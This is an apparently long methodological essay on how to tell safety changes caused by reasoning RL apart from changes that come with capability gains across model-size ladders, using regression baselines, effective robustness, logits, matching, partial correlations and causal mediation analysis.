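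The estimation uses only benchmark scores, not model size, compute or release date. It sets the scale by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Its main advantage over an average is that models need not all have taken the same tests. A score of 40% on a hard benchmark can count for more than a score of 80% on an easy one, because the method also estimates each benchmark's difficulty.

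A single score can hide differences in a model's capability across fields. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI despite being very capable in its own field. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* therefore gives separate scores for mathematics and software engineering. It holds each benchmark's difficulty and slope fixed and re-estimates the model's capability from the benchmarks in one field. A model with a mathematics score of 160 and a general score of 155 does as well in mathematics as expected of a model with an ECI of 160, but less well elsewhere. In Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026), most Claude models scored above their general ECI in software engineering and below it in mathematics, although the mathematics gap was less than a point for Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

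Another objection, from the forum essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, is that modelling assumptions determine the distances between ECI scores, much as they do for IQ, so ten points at the bottom may not be the same increase in ability as ten points at the top. Fitting a straight line between capability and safety assumes that they are the same. The objection applies to every measure discussed here. In practice, researchers can check whether a conclusion still holds on a different scale, for instance after converting percentages to the logistic scale in the formula.

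### What benchmarks share besides size

If larger models do better at everything, a capability score may be only an indirect measure of size. Kearns tested this on the 4,395 models, where the average rank correlation between the 19 BIG-Bench Hard tasks was 0.64. For each task, Kearns fitted an S-shaped curve of score against the logarithm of parameter count, then correlated the residuals across tasks. If size were all the tasks had in common, the average correlation should have fallen to about zero, but it fell only to 0.48.

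A model that does better than its size predicts on one task tends to do so on others, probably because models differ in training data and recipe. The exact figure deserves some caution because Kearns kept every model with complete results, while an earlier study of the same leaderboard cut 3,862 models to 591, partly to remove redundant ones. Even so, an analysis that controls only for parameter count leaves much of general capability uncontrolled.

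Kearns proposes a "structured capabilities model" that gives size and capability separate places. Size influences a small number of capabilities, and the capabilities influence the scores:

capability k of model m = wₖ × log(parameters of m) + a residual for that model

transformed score on task i = Σₖ Lᵢₖ × (capability k) + an error for that task

The transformation straightens the S-shaped curves and accounts for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions. Each L measures how strongly a task depends on a capability. Principal component analysis has no separate error term for each task, so peculiarities of one benchmark's wording or format can end up in the capability score.

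The evidence for the model is mixed. AIC and BIC, two standard criteria that reward fit and penalise complexity, were better with size included, but the measures of absolute fit were slightly better without it. Kearns also emphasises that a conventional factor analysis found one dominant factor, with 72% of the shared variance, whereas the new model divided most of the shared variance among three factors (41%, 36% and 14%). But the version with transformed scores and no information about size found nearly the same three (41%, 37% and 14%), so the transformation, much more than size, seems to have broken up the dominant factor.

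Kearns then hid one task at a time and predicted the best models' scores on it from the other tasks. The average squared error was 1.156 for the new model, 1.473 for principal components and 3.561 for parameter count. The new model's advantage over principal components was not statistically significant, and about 70% of it came from a single task. Both methods predicted scores much more accurately than parameter count did, which is the more useful result for choosing a control.

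### Reasoning RL changes some capabilities more than others

All these measures rely on capabilities rising together. Ordinary scaling mostly raises them together, but reasoning RL may not. The post on "Claudiness" describes two possible explanations for the dominant component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on many kinds of task, so improving that ability improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and rise together because developers pay to improve them all. If the contingent account is right, training on mathematics alone could improve mathematical ability without the usual improvement in the others.

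Tan and colleagues' study of Qwen2.5 models is the most direct test by size. They trained the models on more than 50,000 mathematics problems, ordered from easy to hard, and tested them on 500 others from the same source. The table gives the trained models' accuracy on those 500 problems. The last column gives the largest gain that the study's fitted learning curves allow for base models, estimated from the first 30% of training.

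| Size | Trained from base model | Trained from instruction-tuned model | Largest fitted gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 7.0% | 7.8% | – |
| 1.5B | 11.6% | 13.8% | – |
| 3B | 18.2% | 21.6% | 7 |
| 7B | 33.8% | 38.0% | 19 |
| 14B | 45.0% | 48.8% | 25 |
| 32B | 54.0% | 59.0% | 33 |
| 72B | 60.7% | 61.7% | 31 |

Larger models also learned more from the same number of problems, although the advantage levelled off beyond 32B. Tan and colleagues found the same pattern in Llama 3 models from 1B to 70B.

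The study found marginal gains in programming and science and losses on logic puzzles, which were largest at 14B, but each test had only 164 to 200 items. With 200 items and an accuracy near 50%, the standard error of a score is about 3.5 points, so the study could have missed small transfer effects in either direction.

The uneven gains are a particular problem when comparing models across sizes. Suppose a safety property follows broad knowledge, and reasoning RL changes neither at any size. A capability score based on mathematics would still predict a much larger safety gain at 32B than at 3B. The capability-adjusted change would then grow more negative with size, and reasoning RL would appear to do more harm to larger models even though the safety property had not changed.

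Other experiments found more transfer. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-14B-Base by reinforcement learning on mathematics only. Its average on four mathematics tests rose from 27.7 to 53.8, its score on GPQA, the graduate-level science test, from 42.6 to 57.7, and its score on a programming test from 29.7 to 40.6. Its average on four tests that need little reasoning rose from 45.7 to 53.2. About 18 of the 30 points gained on those four tests combined came from CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, on which the base model had scored only 10. Base models often fail to answer in the required form, so some of the apparent transfer may come from learning to do so.

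*Boosting LLM Reasoning via Human-Inspired Reward Shaping* (2026) reports that training smaller models on mathematics preserved or slightly improved their general reasoning and programming. Huan and colleagues surveyed more than 20 published reasoning models and found that most of those that did well in mathematics failed to transfer the gain to other fields. Gains transferred better in models trained by reinforcement learning than in models trained to imitate worked solutions.

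The newest comparison suggests why the studies disagree. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT, an instruction-tuned model from Google, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but their scores on many other tasks moved in opposite directions. On a set of 240 questions, the trained Qwen model used an average of 2.66 distinct strategies per question, down from 3.24 before training. Favouring a few strategies helps on tasks they suit but hurts on tasks that need others. Researchers therefore cannot assume a standard rate of transfer from mathematics to general capability and have to measure it on the ladder they are studying.

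Cheng and colleagues also show that whether training makes a model more capable can depend on how many attempts are counted. In mathematics, training often raised the share of problems that a model solved on the first try while lowering the share it solved at least once in 1,024 tries. For most safety questions, the first attempt is the better measure because it is what a user normally sees. Success over many tries may matter more when an attacker can try repeatedly.

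### Which way each score errs

Suppose that safety really follows knowledge, K, and gains b points for each point of K. Along a ladder, let the mathematics score M rise by r points for each point of K. A line fitted to mathematics alone then has a slope of b/r. After reasoning RL, that line predicts a safety gain of (b/r)ΔM, when the correct prediction is bΔK. The error is

b × (ΔM/r − ΔK)

In the OLMo 2 ladder, r is about 0.84 and b is about 0.70 for TruthfulQA. The 1B model gained 6.6 points on MATH, which would normally accompany a gain of about 7.9 points on MMLU, but its MMLU score rose by only 0.1. If truthfulness follows knowledge, using MATH to measure capability means attributing about 5.4 points too many to capability, which makes the training look harmful when it was not.

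The opposite error is also possible. Some safety tests may depend on careful reasoning, for example when a model has to notice that several innocent steps add up to a dangerous plan. A knowledge score would hardly reflect an improvement in reasoning, so using it as the control would attribute too little of the safety gain to capability and make the training appear to have a separate effect on safety. For a property that worsens with capability, b is negative and both errors change sign.

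We can't tell from the four OLMo 2 models alone whether a safety score follows MMLU or MATH, because the two benchmarks' scores had a correlation of 0.99 across those models before reinforcement learning. Adding models from families with different strengths could help separate the two, but would also introduce other differences between families.

Researchers should choose most of the anchor benchmarks, the general tests used to compute the capability score, from outside the training domain. For training on mathematics, that means tests of knowledge, reading and common sense, perhaps with some reasoning about unfamiliar material. Researchers should then report the capability-adjusted change under at least three scores: one that excludes mathematics and code, one that includes them, and one based on mathematics alone. If the change has the same sign under all three, the direction of the result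 does not depend on which score is used. If the signs differ, as they do for the 1B model, the data are inconclusive.

Even a general capability index can weight some skills more than others. According to Epoch AI, the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. But mathematics and programming tests weigh heavily in the first component of the data behind the index, so some of that rise may reflect the skills that reasoning RL rewards.

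### Running the anchors

Contamination occurs when test questions appear in the training data. A model can then answer from memory, which makes its capability score too high. Where safety rises with capability, the predicted safety score will also be too high. When a model of one size is compared before and after reasoning RL, contamination from pretraining affects both versions and may largely cancel out. It will not cancel if the mathematics problems used for RL overlap with the anchors, or if the training makes the model better at retrieving remembered answers. New or private questions are less prone to contamination, as are existing questions with altered names and numbers.

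Ceilings are a problem because a ladder covers a wide range of ability. In the ECI formula, the score rises by α × p(1 − p) for each point of capability, where p is the current score as a fraction. This is 0.25α at 50% but 0.0475α at 95%, so a one-point gain in score at 95% represents about five times as much capability as it does at 50%. The same happens near zero, and guessing alone earns 25% on a four-option test. An anchor that suits the 32B model may therefore be uninformative for the 1B model. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, which is a sensible rule to apply to every rung.

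The remaining choice is whether a model may write out its reasoning before it answers an anchor question. The leaderboard that Kearns used did not allow this, and took the answer letter to which the model gave the highest probability. A reasoning model scored this way cannot use what it learned in reasoning RL, so that training may appear to add hardly any capability. In its principal-component analysis, Epoch AI instead took each model's highest score across its reasoning settings, which favours models that offer several settings.

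Reasoning also changes how much each anchor matters for prediction. MMLU and HumanEval became much more important for predicting GSM8K results when Ruan and colleagues let models reason step by step. A safety study should run the anchors under the same conditions as the safety test, with the same permission to reason and the same length limit. If only the safety test allows reasoning, the capability score will miss ability that the model could use on the harmful request.

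## How is the control carried out on a size ladder?

Once every model on a ladder has a safety score S and a capability score C from before and after reasoning RL, the control requires little more than fitting a straight line and doing a subtraction.

1. Fit a straight line, S = a + bC, to the models as they were before reasoning RL. This is the baseline line. Its slope b is the number of safety points that usually come with one point of capability.
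2. For each rung, find the raw change in safety, S₁ − S₀, and the gain in capability, C₁ − C₀. The subscript 0 marks the model before reasoning RL, and 1 marks the same model afterwards.
3. Subtract the change that the line predicts: capability-adjusted change = (S₁ − S₀) − b(C₁ − C₀).
4. Average the adjusted changes over the rungs and attach an interval, mean ± t × s/√n. Here n is the number of rungs, s is the standard deviation of their adjusted changes, and t comes from Student's t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. For a 95% interval, t is 2.78 with five rungs and 3.18 with four.

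Only models without reasoning RL go into the baseline line. Otherwise the effect under study would help to set the standard for judging it.

The adjusted change also equals the model's residual after training minus its residual before. If a model was already below the line before training, that gap therefore doesn't count against the training. The 7B OLMo 2 model, for instance, started 3.4 points below the line relating TruthfulQA to MMLU, and the adjusted change measures only how far it moved from there relative to the line.

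On that ladder, with MMLU as the measure of capability, the adjusted changes in TruthfulQA are +2.2, +0.2, 0.0 and +0.2 points, from the smallest model to the largest. They average +0.6, with an interval from −1.1 to +2.3. For the average of safety tests, the adjusted changes are −2.3, −0.4, −0.6 and −6.0, which average −2.3, with an interval from −6.4 to +1.8. The adjusted change is negative at every model size, but the four values vary so much that the interval includes zero.

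### An example with five rungs

Invented figures make the arithmetic easier to follow. The table shows scores before and after reasoning RL for three safety properties on one ladder.

| Rung | Capability | Property A | Property B | Property C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 → 38 | 40 → 46.4 | 70 → 62 | 40 → 43 |
| 2 | 40 → 50 | 48 → 56 | 70 → 64 | 48 → 51 |
| 3 | 50 → 62 | 56 → 65.6 | 70 → 66 | 56 → 59 |
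| 4 | 60 → 71 | 64 → 72.8 | 70 → 68 | 64 → 67 |
| 5 | 70 → 80 | 72 → 80 | 70 → 70 | 72 → 75 |
| Mean raw change | +10.2 | +8.16 | −4 | +3 |
| Mean adjusted change | – | 0 | −4 | −5.16 |

Before reasoning RL, property A rises by 8 points for every 10 points of capability, so the slope b is 0.8 and the baseline is S = 16 + 0.8C. The smallest model gains 8 points of capability, which predicts a safety gain of 6.4 points, and its actual gain is 6.4. The predicted and actual gains also match at every other size. A developer could truthfully report an average safety improvement of 8 points, but the capability gains predict all of it.

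Property B does not vary with capability before training, so b is 0 and there is nothing to subtract. It falls by 4 points on average (interval −7.9 to −0.1), but the fall shrinks steadily from 8 points on the smallest rung to 0 on the largest.

Property C has the same baseline as property A, but each model gains only 3 points. The adjusted changes range from −3.4 to −6.6, and their average of −5.16 has an interval from −6.6 to −3.7. All five models became safer, but by less than predicted from their capability gains. The subtraction alone can't establish whether this shortfall means the training was harmful, because that is a causal question.

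The baseline points in this example lie exactly on their line, so the slope b has no error, but real scores scatter. If the five baseline scores had a standard deviation of 2 points around the line, the standard error of b would be about 0.06. Multiplying that by the average capability gain of 10.2 gives an additional uncertainty of about 0.65 safety points, which the interval in step 4 does not fully reflect.

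Two of the trained models have capability scores of 71 and 80, above the baseline models' maximum of 70. The score of 71 is hardly a problem, but the prediction at 80 depends on the line staying straight for another 10 points. If property A would ordinarily level off at 72 once capability passed 70, capability would explain none of the largest model's 8-point gain, and the average adjusted change would be +1.8 instead of 0.

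This problem will arise on most ladders, because reasoning RL tends to make the top rung more capable than every model without it. The best remedy is to add to the baseline a larger model without reasoning RL. If that isn't possible, researchers can recompute the average using only the rungs that stay in range. For property B, this changes the result from −4 to −6, because the two excluded models lost the least.

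### One regression for all the models

Researchers can also put the models from before and after training into a single regression:

S = a + bC + dR + e(R × C)

R is 1 for a model that has had reasoning RL and 0 for one that has not. When R is 0, the last two terms are zero and the equation gives the baseline line. When R is 1, it gives a line whose intercept differs from the baseline's by d and whose slope differs by e. The estimated difference between models with and without reasoning RL at the same capability is therefore d + eC. If e is zero, the lines are parallel and the difference is d at every level of capability.

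For property A, both d and e are zero. For property B, d is −15.4 and e is 0.19. This d is so far below zero because it describes a model with a capability score of zero, and the ladder has no such model. If we subtract 50 from every capability score before fitting, d describes a model in the middle of the ladder and is −5.9. The positive e means that the gap shrinks by about 0.19 points for each point of capability. Averaged over the five trained models, d + eC is −4, the same as the mean adjusted change.

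Leaving out the e term forces the lines to be parallel, so the trained models help determine b. For property B, the slope becomes 0.10 and d becomes −5.0 instead of −4. The difference is modest here, but it comes entirely from the trained models' influence on their own baseline.

Giving each rung its own intercept to account for each model appearing twice is riskier. The regression then doesn't use the 40-point capability gap between the smallest and largest models, and estimates b only from differences among the capability gains, which range from 8 to 12. For property B, this gives a slope of 1.14 and a d of −15.6, even though the property did not vary with capability before training. A better way to handle the repeated models is to keep the pooled equation and treat the two versions of each rung as one unit when computing the interval.

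The organisers of the BabyLM challenge, a competition to train language models on small amounts of text, used a regression of this kind. The previous year's top entries had used a lot of compute, so it was unclear whether they had done well because of clever designs or long training. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) regresses the average text score on the logarithm of training compute, the type of architecture and the competition track. Each additional unit of log compute was associated with 2.7 more points. An architecture's coefficient in such a regression is its advantage at equal compute, much as d is the difference at equal capability.

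### Effective robustness

Researchers in image recognition worked out the same control several years ago. A model that labels photographs usually does worse on pictures from a new source, but models that do well on familiar pictures tend to do well on new ones too. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 models for ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They found that many apparent gains in robustness were no larger than higher accuracy on familiar pictures would predict.

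They give the example of a model that scores 80% on the ordinary test and 75% on new pictures, and another that scores 90% and 76%. The more accurate model is one point better on the new pictures, yet it loses 14 points to the change of source, while the other loses 5. To separate robustness from accuracy, Taori and colleagues fitted a baseline β to 78 standard models without any special robustness training and defined

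effective robustness of model f = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is accuracy on the ordinary test and acc₂ is accuracy on the new pictures. If we replace acc₁ with capability and acc₂ with safety, the formula gives a model's residual from the baseline line. The residuals before reasoning RL average to zero over a whole ladder, so the average residual after it equals the mean adjusted change.

Taori and colleagues also report the raw change ("relative robustness"), and they want a useful method to improve both the raw and adjusted changes. Models trained to withstand tiny malicious changes to images show why. On the hardest frames of one set of videos, these models were on average 6.7 points more accurate than the baseline predicted. But ResNet-50 networks with this training were on average 8.5 points less accurate on the same frames than a ResNet-50 without it. The training had reduced ordinary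 accuracy so much that the baseline predicted very low accuracy on these frames, which the models exceeded. A safety method that makes a model much less capable could produce a misleadingly good adjusted change in the same way.

How far the precedent carries over depends on how well a line fits. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) examined more than 3,000 image models in *Accuracy on the Line* and often found that a line fit very closely. Across 1,060 models tested on a remake of one standard test set, the line explained over 99% of the variance. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line rather than off it. Using a line as the baseline assumes that ordinary scaling has this effect.

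The pattern had exceptions. On images of breast tissue from a new hospital, models that were all about 95% accurate on images from familiar hospitals ranged from chance level to about 95%, so no baseline could have predicted the next model's accuracy there. On wildlife photographs, models pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line from models trained from scratch, which is a good reason to check before pooling base and instruction-tuned models in one baseline. Both accuracies in these studies measure the same skill on different pictures, so a tight line is less surprising than it would be between capability and safety.

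A baseline can also bend. ImageNet-A is a test set made up only of pictures that a ResNet-50 had misclassified. Models weaker than ResNet-50 scored near chance on it, and scores rose rapidly among stronger models, so Taori and colleagues fitted separate lines on either side of the bend. Safety tests made from prompts that one model failed may behave similarly, in which case a single straight line fitted to the whole ladder would predict the wrong scores for models near the bend.

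The result also depends on when the models are measured. In *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021) took models pretrained on large image collections and measured them after every pass through a new training set. Effective robustness rose, peaked and then gradually faded, even as accuracy on both the ordinary and the new pictures kept rising. On the remade ImageNet test, effective robustness had vanished by the end. Comparing only the start and the end would have missed the peak. If a developer has saved intermediate versions from reasoning RL, computing the adjusted change for several of them would show whether an effect is growing or fading.

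### Scores near 0 and 100%

A straight-line fit can predict safety scores outside the 0–100% range. For example, if safety rises from 60% to 90% while capability rises from 30 to 60, the line predicts 105% at a capability of 75. No model can score that high, so the adjusted change would be negative however well the model's training had worked.

Taori and colleagues therefore convert accuracies to logits before fitting. The logit of a proportion p is

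logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

The logit of p is 0 when p is 50%, grows without limit as p approaches 100%, and falls without limit as p approaches 0. Adding a fixed amount to the logit multiplies the odds by a fixed factor. Going from 98% to 99% roughly doubles the odds of a safe response and raises the logit by 0.70, about as much as going from 50% to 67%. Logits suit safety scores because going from 98% to 99% halves the number of unsafe responses, even though it adds only one percentage point.

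After fitting the line in logits, researchers convert the prediction back to a percentage and subtract it from the actual score, so the result is in percentage points. Miller and colleagues used the probit, a similar conversion based on the normal distribution, and found that either conversion made the lines substantially more precise.

The choice between a straight line and a logit line hardly matters for property A, because its scores stay between 40 and 80. At a capability of 80, the straight line through the five baseline models predicts 80, and a logit line through the same models predicts 79.6. The choice matters more for refusal tests, on which many models score above 90%.

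Logits have some practical drawbacks. A score of exactly 0 or 100% has no finite logit, so researchers usually add half a response to both the safe and unsafe counts before converting. Near 0 or 100%, a few responses can also change the logit a lot. On a test of 200 prompts, having one failure instead of two changes it by about 0.7. And a capability score from principal components is not a percentage, so researchers who use one can convert only the safety score.

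### More than one reference test

Reasoning RL raises mathematics scores more than general-knowledge scores, and conclusions about the same training can be opposite depending on which score is used as the control. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) found a similar problem in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, which compared image models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned pictures. The YFCC models looked more robust when ImageNet accuracy was the reference, but the ImageNet models mostly looked more robust when the reference was accuracy on a YFCC test. Each group looked better when the reference test did not match its training data, because a lower reference score lowers the accuracy expected under distribution shift.

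Their solution is to use both tests at once. If x and y are a model's accuracies on the two reference tests, the baseline becomes

logit(expected accuracy) = w₁ logit(x) + w₂ logit(y) + c

Least squares estimates the weights w₁ and w₂ and the constant c by fitting a plane instead of a line. With ImageNet as the only reference, YFCC models were on average 2.59 points better than expected on four sets of unusual pictures, and models trained on another captioned collection, LAION, were 5.96 points better. With both references, the advantages shrank to 0.77 and 0.00 points, respectively. On one set, containing artistic renditions of objects, using both references raised the share of variance explained by the baseline for the LAION comparison from 22% to 98%.

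The equivalent for reasoning RL would be S = a + b₁K + b₂M, where K is general knowledge and M is mathematics. The adjusted change would then subtract b₁ times the gain in knowledge and b₂ times the gain in mathematics. But on an ordinary ladder the two scores rise almost together, as they do across the OLMo 2 models, so b₁ and b₂ can hardly be estimated separately. Shi and colleagues avoided this by training additional models on mixtures of the two collections in different proportions. A developer could do much the same by training baseline models on different amounts of mathematical text, but outsiders with a finished ladder cannot.

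### Matching on capability

Matching compares a trained model directly with an untrained model of the same capability, without using the line. In the five-rung example, the second rung after reasoning RL has a capability score of 50, the same as the third rung before RL. On property A, both models score 56. On property B, the trained model scores 64 and the untrained one 70, a difference of −6. On property C, the trained model scores 51 and the untrained one 56, a difference of −5.

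The comparison is easy to explain and doesn't require the line to be straight. But the two models differ in size, so the result still includes any effect of size on safety that doesn't come through capability. Exact matches are also rare. The trained models at 38, 62 and 71 have near neighbours at 40, 60 and 70, but the model at 80 has none.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, used matching on a larger scale to test whether groups of five dissimilar models agree on wrong answers less often than other groups do. They compared each selected group with random groups whose average accuracy and spread of accuracy were both within half a standard deviation of the selected group's. If fewer than 50 random groups qualified, they widened the limit in steps, up to two standard deviations.

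They then used a regression to remove the small differences in capability that remained after matching. The same correction works in the five-rung example. On property A, the smallest trained model scores 46.4 and its nearest untrained neighbour scores 48, an apparent deficit of 1.6 points. The trained model's capability is 2 points lower, which at a slope of 0.8 accounts for 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 points, so the corrected difference is zero. Corrected matching uses the slope only across capability gaps of a point or two, so an error in the slope affects the result much less than it would across a gain of 10 points.

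### Panels without a ladder

Many comparisons involve models from several developers, with no version of each model from before reasoning RL. Nobody can compute a raw change for such a panel, let alone adjust it. Researchers can still ask whether two measures go together among models of similar capability, for instance whether models that refuse harmful requests also resist jailbreaks. Partial rank correlation answers this in a few steps:

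1. Rank the models on each of the two measures and on capability, giving tied models the average of the ranks they share.
2. Regress the ranks on the first measure on the capability ranks, and keep the residuals.
3. Do the same for the other measure.
4. Correlate the two sets of residuals.

With capability as the only control and an ordinary correlation in the last step, the result is

r(x, y given C) = (r_xy − r_xC × r_yC) / √((1 − r_xC²)(1 − r_yC²))

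where each r on the right is an ordinary rank correlation. Suppose two safety tests have a correlation of 0.60 with each other, and correlations of 0.80 and 0.70 with capability. The partial correlation is then only 0.09. Nearly all of the apparent agreement between the tests was agreement with capability.

A rank correlation can handle any relation that steadily rises or falls, provided that it is close to a straight line in ranks, and one extreme score cannot dominate the result. But like any correlation, it does not measure how many points of safety a training method gained or lost.

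*Safety, or Just Capability?* applies the procedure to agent benchmarks but ranks the residuals again before the last step. To judge whether a result could be chance, it shuffles the residuals of one measure 99,999 times and counts how often the shuffled data give an equally strong correlation. Because models from one developer tend to resemble one another, it also resamples whole developers to see how much the result depends on a few companies.

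Resampling needs similar care when the data consist of pairs of models. Tieman and Markou studied 703 pairs drawn from only 38 models, so each model appeared in 37 pairs. They resampled models rather than pairs, because treating the pairs as independent would have made the intervals much too narrow.

The residuals can also come from a single training run. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025), Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues trained OPT and OLMo 2 models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and tested them repeatedly during training on several unfamiliar sets of sentences. They removed the part of each result that could be predicted from performance on familiar sentences, then correlated what remained between test sets. The correlation between the same two test sets could be positive in one model and negative in another. Likewise, two safety tests that still agree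 after controlling for capability on one size ladder may disagree on another.

### How much the form of the control matters

"Controlling for capability" can mean subtracting a straight-line fit, a curved fit or a straight-line fit on ranks, and whether an effect appears can depend on the choice. Tieman and Markou provide the clearest example, although their outcome is not a safety score. They estimated how differently two models compose their answers to open-ended prompts, and asked whether pairs that differ more give the same wrong answer less often on ten benchmarks. They controlled for each pair's average accuracy and for the accuracy gap between its two models, and entered these controls in several ways.

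| Form of the capability control | Partial rank correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.269 | −0.318 to −0.220 |
| Linear | −0.077 | −0.188 to +0.034 |
| Quadratic | −0.140 | −0.246 to −0.035 |
| Ranks | −0.148 | −0.245 to −0.050 |

A researcher who tried only the linear control would have reported no clear relation, but with the other forms of the control, pairs that differed more shared fewer wrong answers.

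Tieman and Markou traced the discrepancy to curvature. After the linear adjustment, the squares and product of the two capability controls still explained about 30% of the remaining variation in shared wrong answers, and some of the remaining variation in how differently the models wrote. On seven of the ten benchmarks, the parts of the two measures explained this way were positively correlated, which pulled a negative result towards zero. The linear control had therefore removed too little of capability's influence, and the quadratic and rank results deserve more trust. In other data, the leftover influence could just as easily create a spurious correlation.

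The choice of controls had a similar effect. The correlation was −0.053 with only the accuracy gap held fixed, in ranks, and −0.148 with both the gap and the average accuracy held fixed.

The form of the control does not always matter. Boglioni and colleagues compared straight lines with flexible curves and found only minor differences. A researcher can't know in advance whether the form will matter, and a five-rung ladder gives little evidence, since a quadratic curve has three parameters and will usually seem to fit five baseline points well. The practical course is to choose the main form before seeing the safety results, preferably the logit form for scores near a limit, and then to show the result under at least one other form. If the sign of the result changes between forms, the ladder does not establish the direction of the safety change.

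### What to report

The most useful thing to publish is the full table of safety and capability scores for every rung, before and after reasoning RL. With it, anyone can plot the points, refit the line and try another form of control. The table should come with a list of the anchor benchmarks and their settings, and a plain statement of what the capability score leaves out, such as tool use or planning. Scores for all the models should come from the same test procedure. *Safety, or Just Capability?* replaced the developers' published capability scores with its own measurements, using the same questions for every model.

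A report should also give the slope of the baseline line with its uncertainty, name the models used to fit it, and identify any trained models outside its range. It should show the raw and adjusted changes side by side, both at each model size and on average, because either average alone can mislead.

Unusable responses need to be counted separately. On one agent benchmark in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, the share of valid outputs ranged from 38.7% to 100% across models. The paper recalculates the scores with every invalid output counted as safe, and again with every one counted as a failure. On a size ladder, this check matters most for the smallest models, where reasoning RL may change how often a model produces a readable answer.

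A sufficient summary for property B would be "Safety fell by 4.0 points on average (95% interval 0.1 to 7.9), and the gain in capability predicted no change in safety. The fall was 8 points in the smallest model and zero in the largest. Two of the five trained models were more capable than any baseline model, and without them the average fall was 6 points."

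## What causal question does the adjusted change answer, and when does it mislead?

In the five-rung example, property C rose by 3 points after reasoning RL, about 5 fewer than expected from the gain in capability. We can interpret this shortfall as harm from the training, hidden by rising capability, only under assumptions that we can't test by subtraction.

### Total and direct effects

Reasoning RL can change safety by raising capability or by changing behaviour directly. For example, refusing a mathematics problem never earns a reward, so the model may learn to attempt any request it receives.

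Capability is therefore a mediator, a variable through which a cause produces part of its effect. The total effect of the training includes everything it does to safety. The direct effect is whatever doesn't pass through capability, including the effects of longer answers and new habits. If all the relations are straight lines,

total effect = d + g × b

Here d is the direct effect, g is the capability the training adds, and b is the number of safety points each point of capability causes. For property C, 3 = −5.16 + 10.2 × 0.8.

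The raw change estimates the total effect, provided that the two versions of each model differ only in the training and take the same tests. The adjusted change estimates d, but only under some further assumptions:

1. No unmeasured factor affects both capability and safety.
2. The capability score contains little error.
3. A point of capability gained in reasoning RL changes safety as much as a point of difference between two baseline models.
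4. The relation stays straight over the whole range of scores.

*A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2022) defines the controlled direct effect as the effect of a treatment with the mediator held constant. Holding capability constant here would require a model that went through reasoning RL without becoming more capable, which is hard to build. It is easier to imagine an ordinary model that reached the reasoning model's capability some other way, such as by longer pretraining. The direct effect is the difference in safety between the two models.

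A developer deciding whether to replace a model with its reasoning version needs the total effect, which for property C is a gain of 3 points. A regulator deciding whether a model is safe enough to release needs the safety score itself, and needs the direct effect only to check a claim that reasoning training is a safety intervention. A safety researcher needs the direct effect to learn how the training changed the model's behavior apart from making it more capable.

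### Lord's paradox

Statisticians have argued for decades about a puzzle with the same structure. Lord (1967), in *A Paradox in the Interpretation of Group Comparisons*, imagined a university that weighs its students in September and again in June. One statistician finds that neither the men nor the women changed weight on average and sees no sign that the year affected the sexes differently. Another compares men and women who started at the same weight and finds that the men gained more.

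Both can be right about the same data. Suppose the men average 70 kg and the women 60 kg on both dates, and that within each sex a student who starts 1 kg heavier finishes 0.6 kg heavier on average. A man who starts at 65 kg should then finish at about 67 kg, and a woman who starts at the same weight at about 63 kg. Men finish about 4 kg heavier on average than women with the same starting weight, although neither group's average changed.

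Lord concluded that no statistical procedure could reliably allow for preexisting differences between the groups. Pearl (2016) is more optimistic in *Lord's Paradox Revisited*, which treats starting weight as a mediator because sex affects starting weight, which in turn affects weight gain. The first statistician estimated the total effect of sex and the second estimated the direct effect, so their conclusions conflict only if both are taken as answers to the same question.

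The raw and adjusted changes on a size ladder differ in the same way, so neither corrects the other. But Pearl's solution assumes that no hidden factor affects both the mediator and the outcome, which is a strong assumption for language models.

### A hidden cause of capability and safety

Suppose a developer filters the pretraining data of some models more carefully, which adds 10 points to both capability and safety. Suppose also that capability has no effect on safety, and that reasoning RL adds 10 points to capability but doesn't affect safety, directly or indirectly.

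| Pretraining data | Capability before → after RL | Safety before → after RL |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 50 → 60 | 60 → 60 |
| Filtered | 60 → 70 | 70 → 70 |

The raw change in safety is zero, which is correct. But the baseline through the two models without reasoning RL has a slope of 1, so it predicts a gain of 10 points, and the adjusted change is −10. Matching on capability gives the same wrong answer. At a capability of 60, the model with reasoning RL scores 60 on safety and the model without it scores 70, because the first reached that capability through RL and the second through better data.

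Capability is a collider here, meaning a common effect of two causes, reasoning RL and data quality. The two are unrelated in the table as a whole, but among models of equal capability, those with reasoning RL have worse data. Comparing these models therefore makes the harm from worse data look like an effect of the training. If the hidden factor instead raised capability and lowered safety, as a large collection of technical text on weapons might, the same comparison would make the training appear to have a safety benefit it didn't have.

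Cinelli and colleagues analyse this arrangement. Adjusting for the mediator gives the controlled direct effect when the hidden factor is absent. The hidden factor biases the adjusted estimate, but not the unadjusted estimate of the total effect.

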